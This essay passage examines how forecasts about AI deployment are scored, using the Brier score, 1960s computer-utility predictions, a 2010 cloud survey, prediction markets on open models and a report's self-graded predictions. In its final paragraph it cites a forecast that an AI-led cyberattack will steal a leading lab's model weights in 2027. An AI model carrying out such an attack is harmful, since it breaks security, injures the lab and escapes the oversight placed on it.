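How long a lab waits to release a model may depend on how it values research against sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in 2026, or about $16 billion a quarter. If holding back a new model for three months cost it a fifth of its sales in that period, it would lose roughly $3 billion. A company that needs the money for data centres would probably release the model, but one that expected the delay to win it the race to AGI might accept the loss.

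## How deployment forecasts have been scored

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's predictions, including one that open source would "fade", a word the grader had to define after the event. Forecasting sites try to avoid this by attaching resolution criteria to each question in advance. These are written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, and good ones name an event, a deadline and a source of evidence. Few questions about AI deployment have both clear criteria and a known answer, so it helps to look at older forecasts about where computing would happen, some of them sixty years old.

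### The Brier score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 15 percent chance scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 if it happens and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

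Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If they forecast 70 percent, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they forecast 100 percent, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

A single bad score proves little, because events with a 15 percent chance should happen about one time in seven. The score also depends on how the outcome is judged. A 15 percent forecast scores 0.72 if the event is judged to have happened and 0.02 if it is not, and disagreement over outcomes has been a serious problem for questions about open models.

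### The computer utility

In the 1960s computers were large and expensive, and new time-sharing systems let many people use one at once over telephone lines. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) predicted an "information utility" that would sell computing much as power companies sell electricity. Greenberger expected the equipment and programs to need so much capital that the industry would be either a regulated monopoly or dominated by one or two giant firms. Greenberger also wrote that, barring unforeseen obstacles, the service might be "as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today".

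Other forecasters set shorter deadlines. *Timesharing*, from History of Computer Communications, quotes Manley Irwin of the US telecommunications regulator, who wrote in 1966 that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the public within a decade. In 1969 General Electric's managers believed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant.

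For a while these forecasts looked reasonable. According to *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service*, in *Communications of the ACM*, outside processing services made up more than a quarter of American spending on computing by 1970. A recession that year bankrupted many of the firms that sold these services. The industry recovered, but the personal computer destroyed it in about 1983 and 1984. A regular time-sharing customer paid perhaps $300 a month, so a $2,400 PC would pay for itself in eight months. The PC also responded instantly and needed no telephone line.

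The same comparison doesn't yet favour local AI for most people. The light personal-agent user described earlier would need more than 11 years to recover the price of the computer. A heavy user who sends long queries at full price is much closer to the time-sharing customer of 1983.

Remote computing later returned because communication became very cheap while companies' own systems became harder to maintain. How accurate the 1960s forecasts look therefore depends on when they are judged. In 1970 they seemed to be coming true, in 1990 they looked badly wrong, and today Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing on demand much as Greenberger imagined. He also suggested that big users of computers might become suppliers, which fits Amazon, a retailer founded thirty years later.

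Forecasts without a deadline benefit most from this kind of hindsight. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits Parkhill's 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, with predicting features that became widespread in the 2010s, such as supply that expands with demand and seems unlimited. That is a fair description of the cloud, but a company that followed the book's vision in 1980 would have invested in time-sharing just before it collapsed.

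The term "computer utility" is also vague. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again*, a history of the idea, compares the time-sharing of the 1960s and 1970s with cloud computing and questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed.

Ware (1967) expected both central and personal machines, while some other forecasters in the 1960s saw a choice between them. *The Computer in Your Future* predicted that computing power would be as readily available as telephone service, and that computers would be small, powerful and inexpensive. Both predictions came true. This was probably the best of these forecasts, although Ware's two claims don't specify how much work people would do on each kind of machine.

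### The cloud by 2020

The closest precedent for today's surveys on AI deployment is a survey that Pew Research Center and Elon University ran from December 2009 to January 2010. Pew's *The future of cloud computing* reports that 71 percent of 895 respondents agreed that by 2020 most people would work in internet-based applications and smartphone apps rather than with software on a general-purpose PC, while 27 percent chose the opposite statement. The respondents were technology experts and other engaged internet users who had volunteered to take part.

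European business statistics suggest that the majority expected the change too soon. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 19 percent of EU businesses used cloud computing in 2016, 36 percent in 2020 and 42 percent in 2021, according to Greek City Times' *Greece nearly last in cloud computing usage; Cyprus fairs much better*. By 2025 the share paying for cloud services was 52.7 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. That figure includes even businesses that paid only for email.

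Office software comes closer to what the statement described. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 28 percent of Irish businesses bought it as a cloud service in 2020 and 43 percent in 2021. This one-year rise of 15 points, perhaps because of the pandemic, shows how much a forecast's score can depend on its target year.

These figures can't settle the question, because they cover businesses and the statement was about people. Large firms, which each employ many people, may use the cloud more. The figures also leave out free services such as the basic version of Google Docs. Still, well under half of businesses were paying for any cloud service in 2020, so it seems unlikely that most people had stopped working with PC software by then.

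The statement is hard to score because it combines several claims. One is about where people would work. The others are that software developers would aim mainly at phones and the internet, and that they would do so because most innovation would happen there. The claim about developers held up better than the claim about work, but respondents who believed only one of the two had no way to show this in their answers.

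The statement also grouped smartphone apps with the cloud, although an app can do much of its computing on the phone. A model running on a phone would therefore have counted in favour of the prediction that people would move away from software on their own machines. A question about local AI would have to separate whether a program runs locally or in the cloud from what kind of device people use it on.

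Pew summarized the result more broadly than the statement was worded. It said respondents expected most people to use software online and share information through remote servers, and it counted Facebook's 500 million users as already being in the cloud. By that standard, the forecast was already partly true when it was made.

In the anonymous comments collected in Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* (2010), one respondent called the choice a "false dichotomy" and another called it "too binary". One thought the prediction was about as close to certain as a ten-year forecast could be. Another expected the cloud to grow quickly but to stay below, or perhaps close to, half of all applications by 2020. That forecast was probably more accurate.

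The survey has no proper Brier score because 71 percent is a share of people, not a probability. Treated as a probability, 71 percent would score 0.50 if the statement was false and 0.08 if it was true. Pew also warned that the surveys were meant to record attitudes, not to forecast.

The organisers later looked back at some of their surveys. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight predictions about 2020, on subjects such as mobile access and virtual reality, but did not include the cloud question. The choice of predictions matters in any such review, because a record that covers only some of them can look better or worse than the full record.

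### What counts as a frontier open model

Questions about open models often use the word "frontier", whose meaning changes with every release. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about several dates in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. Metaculus resolved the question as "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, and annulled it for 2026, which means that nobody receives a score for that date.

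In late December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 percent chance for 1 January 2025, which is the forecast that scored 0.7225. They also gave 25 percent for 2026 and 30 percent for 2028.

The size of the error is odd because, with only days left, nearly all the relevant models were already public. The forecasters were probably unsure mostly about how someone would interpret "frontier". "Yes" is hard to defend on a strict reading, because OpenAI's o1 was already available and DeepSeek R1, the first open model to come close to it, didn't appear until later in January. "Yes" is reasonable if a model a few months behind still counts. The forecasters may therefore have understood the state of AI quite well despite their terrible score.

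Metaculus had annulled the 2026 question by early November 2025, about two months before the question's date of 1 January 2026. It could not yet have known which models would exist on that date, so the reason was most likely a problem with the question itself. Even careful forecasters therefore got no feedback on the accuracy of their 2026 forecasts.

Annulment can also be a planned part of a question. In another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of a frontier open model both if an AI won a coding competition in 2024 and if none did. No AI won, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed a win and resolved the other as "yes", for a Brier score of 0.64.

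Questions with a fixed target are much easier to resolve. GPT-4 stays the same while the frontier moves, so it was a fixed target for Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*. The question covered the period before 2027 and resolved as "yes". The final forecast was 99 percent, which scores 0.0001. That score is weak evidence of foresight, since forecasters could update their answers until it was obvious that open models had caught up. Forecasters can be compared fairly only on forecasts made on the same date.

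A question can name a fixed model and still be hard to score if its other criteria are vague. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required better results on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be chosen later. It also required a consensus among AI researchers. People who bet before the author chose X were partly betting on what number the author would choose.

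*Long list of AI questions* gives a more precise definition of a leading lab: one that, in the last two years, has completed a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Anyone with good estimates of computing power could apply this rule. But a factor of 100 is generous, so labs whose models are far behind could still count as leading.

### Questions with doubtful premises

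Traders in Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* put the chance at 74 percent. One trader objected that open models were not already a year behind, and estimated that the gap had never exceeded eight months since mid-2023 and that DeepSeek R1 had cut it to about four and a half. Most published measurements also put the lag well under a year.

If the premise is false, the word "remain" makes the question ambiguous. A judge could resolve it as "no" because open models were never in that position to begin with, or could consider only the gap in 2030. The trader called the question unfalsifiable and suspected that the answer would depend on the opinion of Scott Alexander, the blogger whose predictions inspired the market. The price of 74 percent therefore reflects both beliefs about AI and guesses about how the judge will interpret the question.

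The AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a question with better criteria but a similar flaw in its background. In Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, traders estimate the lag in 2027. The criteria measure the lag at release by taking the release date of the best open-weight model and subtracting the date when the public first got a closed model that was at least as good on average across a diverse range of benchmarks.

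The background text gives the usual delay as 24 months, citing GPT-4 and the largest version of Llama 3. Those models came out in March 2023 and July 2024, about 16 months apart. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training would give nearly 24 months, but under the criteria the delay starts at public release. The criteria also require comparing an open model with the first closed model to match it. By Raschka's figures, the lag for that Llama model was only 71 days.

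Traders don't seem to have relied on the 24-month figure. They expected a lag of 9.3 months and gave only a 6 percent chance of a lag longer than 24 months. The market has several thresholds, and each can have its own Brier score. The table shows the traders' scores if the lag in 2027 were 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

| Lag longer than | Traders' probability | Outcome at 64 days | Brier score |
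|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 82% | Yes | 0.0324 |
| 2 months | 72% | Yes | 0.0784 |
| 6 months | 50% | No | 0.2500 |
| 12 months | 26% | No | 0.0676 |
| 24 months | 6% | No | 0.0036 |
| 48 months | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The average is 0.07. A forecaster certain that the lag would be between 12 and 24 months would get two thresholds completely wrong and average 0.33, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time.

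Very few people had traded in this market, so its prices are weak evidence of what informed people think. Such prices can also be unstable. On Carlini's version of the question for 2030, Manifold traders gave a 19 percent chance in September 2025 that the lag would exceed 24 months. By April 2026 the price had risen to 62 percent, although the measured lag was still only a matter of months. A few bets could easily have caused the change.

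A market on OpenAI's plans had much clearer criteria. In spring 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* gave OpenAI a 79 percent chance of publishing the weights of a reasoning model, or of a language model at least as advanced as GPT-3, before August, and an 87 percent chance of doing so before September. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August, slightly later than traders had expected, so the first forecast scored 0.62 and the second 0.02.

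The prices in that market were also inconsistent. Traders gave a release before November an 84 percent chance, which was lower than the chance they gave a release before September, even though any release before September is also a release before November. Someone could have profited from the mistake, but with so little play money at stake, few people had much reason to look for it.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

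The longest public record of AI predictions is in the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits get half credit.

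These percentages are hard to interpret because the predictions have no stated probabilities. Getting 33 of 69 right would be very impressive if informed people would have given each prediction a 25 percent chance, but poor if they would have given each 60 percent. Benaich and colleagues reply that most of their predictions concern unusual events, which seems true of many, but nobody can calculate a Brier score without probabilities.

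For the predictions made up to 2024, the success rate with half credit was 75 percent for industry, 63 percent for research, 44 percent for hardware and 38 percent for both geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment rates rest on only four predictions each. The review's explanation is that its predictions of what developers will do within a year are more accurate than its predictions of what governments and dealmakers will do. Decisions about releasing weights or restricting access involve all of these groups, so deployment may be one of the harder topics to forecast.

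State of AI Report publishes every verdict with a reason, which most forecasters don't do, and this lets readers check the grades. One grade worth checking is for the prediction that a major lab would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. In July 2026, State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* said a strong hit would require a major frontier lab to release, or commit to releasing, a model at or near the frontier, and to explicitly justify this by American competitiveness or policy.

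State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) later graded the prediction a hit. It cited releases by Poolside and NVIDIA, a commitment to open weights by the start-up Reflection, and major labs' support for open-weight advocacy. A partial hit would have been easier to defend. The piece doesn't say that any of the released models was near the frontier, or that a lab released one to please the administration. Reflection had also presented itself as America's open frontier lab in October 2025, so its commitment was hardly a change of direction.

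The grade also affects other forecasters' scores. In March 2026, traders on Manifold gave this prediction a 15 percent chance, so they score 0.7225 if it counts as a hit and 0.0225 if it doesn't. Which score they get depends entirely on how strictly the grader reads "major", "frontier" and "to win over".

Another hit was the review's prediction that growing inference work would lead a large AI company to obtain an inference chip business. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", which seems to conflict with the review's stated rule of never editing the original wording. The evidence was that OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising huge sums and that cloud companies were designing their own chips.

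Investors may benefit when people believe certain predictions, but a more common problem is that people who grade their own forecasts tend to go by what they remember meaning instead of what they wrote. The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario. Having an outsider assign the grades would be a simple improvement in both cases.

### The right trend and the wrong company

One miss in the State of AI Report's record is about local AI. The 2024 edition predicted that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the move to personal AI running on people's devices. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* says that the move happened, but that small open-weight models and new chips in many makers' devices drove it. Apple delayed its improved Siri to 2026, and in January of that year agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model to power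 it.

The prediction combined two forecasts, one about what would happen and one about who would cause it. Naming a company made the prediction more vivid but much less likely to come true. For example, if the trend had an 80 percent chance of happening, and Apple had a 30 percent chance of driving it if it did, the whole prediction had a 24 percent chance of coming true (0.8 × 0.3).

The review attributes the mistake to treating good research papers as a sign that good products would follow, and to underestimating how much a large model would matter for the quality of an assistant. Apple had a huge number of devices and its own chips, but still needed a model too large for any phone.

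The claim that the trend itself came true also calls for some caution, because the prediction never defined "momentum" and nobody has good figures for how much AI runs on people's own devices. Small models clearly improved, which is evidence that more local use was possible. But Siri's new model runs in a data centre, so the same episode could support a forecast that the most useful assistants will stay in data centres.

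Timing is another common reason for the review's misses. In 2018 the review predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Like the forecasts of computer utilities, the prediction would help someone planning a factory but not someone betting on the next twelve months.

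### Benchmark forecasts and the rest

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament with 111 questions about AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share of the stock market, though this could have been chance.

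Prieto found no net bias across all the questions combined, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Most of the tournament's questions asked for a number rather than a yes or no, so it used a different score from Brier's. A forecast scores higher the more probability it puts near the true value, and scores zero if it treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numeric answers. About 70 percent of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that the forecasters only narrowly beat chance, despite the prize money, and that these questions may have been harder than usual.

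Prieto suggests that this pattern could arise because AI gets better at tests faster than people put it to use, but doubts that all the measures were relevant. The questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the results may not apply to the much larger market of 2026.

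Later panels also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that specialists and superforecasters did so on three earlier tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. In the institute's late-2025 survey question on hard programming problems, the median expert forecast 14 percent for 2026, but GPT-5.2 soon reached the median forecast for 2030.

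That miss was real, but a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some model could solve. Each problem was worth almost seven points, so the jump in the score probably exaggerates the jump in ability.

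The 2010 survey on cloud computing and the tournament's economic questions both weakly suggest that people expect actual use to change sooner than it does. The experts' underestimates of benchmark progress don't show that they will also underestimate how quickly firms adopt open models or move AI onto their own machines. Raising every forecast to correct for the benchmark error could therefore make the forecasts of adoption worse.

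### Too few answers

A fair comparison of forecasters needs many more settled questions than anyone has on AI deployment. Suppose someone says 70 percent on every question and is right 70 percent of the time. Their expected Brier score is 0.21, only 0.04 better than answering 50 percent to everything. But each question scores either 0.09 or 0.49, so luck has a large effect on the average. The typical size of that effect is

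standard error = 0.183 ÷ √(number of questions)

where 0.183 is the standard deviation of the score on one question. The advantage of 0.04 is twice the standard error only after about 84 questions. With ten questions, the standard error is 0.058, larger than the advantage itself.

The questions would also have to be independent. A single release, such as DeepSeek R1, can decide several questions about open models, so ten such questions may contain little more information than two or three. Surveys about AI also tend to ask about things other than deployment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which about half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research and the other half covered real-world effects.

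Precise criteria can prevent wasted questions. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) requires an open model to hold first place on a major overall leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027, about 91 days, with each day of a tie counting as half. An automated forecast from mid-2026 put the chance of this at 13 percent, and the chance that an open model reaches first place at all at roughly 35 to 45 percent. Together these imply that a model that reached first place would have about a one in three chance of staying there long enough. One reason is that a leading model usually keeps first place for only about seven weeks. The forecast is easy to score if everyone agrees on the leaderboard. Dborin's forecast of an open frontier model on 3 December 2026 was similarly precise, because it named both a measure and a date.

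Some deployment questions, such as whether AI is "mostly local" or whether a lab is "withholding" its best model, involve judgement and can't have such exact criteria. *Long list of AI questions* suggests leaving fuzzy questions to a "resolution council", a group of people who agree to decide the answer. A council could judge things that no leaderboard measures, although forecasters would again be partly predicting its members' opinions.

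One forecast close to its expected date shows why its terms need to be defined before it is scored. In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, estimated when an open model would match Anthropic's Mythos. Their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it had already passed Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class as Mythos, on Raschka's general index. But Mythos became famous for hacking, and in July Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest closed models at hacking. The forecast may therefore have come true early on the general index but still be unresolved on hacking.

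The State of AI Report predicts that in 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed frontier model. Such a theft would change access to the model more abruptly than any planned release. The prediction may be hard to grade even though the outcome is binary, because the lab might not notice the theft or might keep it secret. A year without news of a theft therefore wouldn't prove the prediction wrong.
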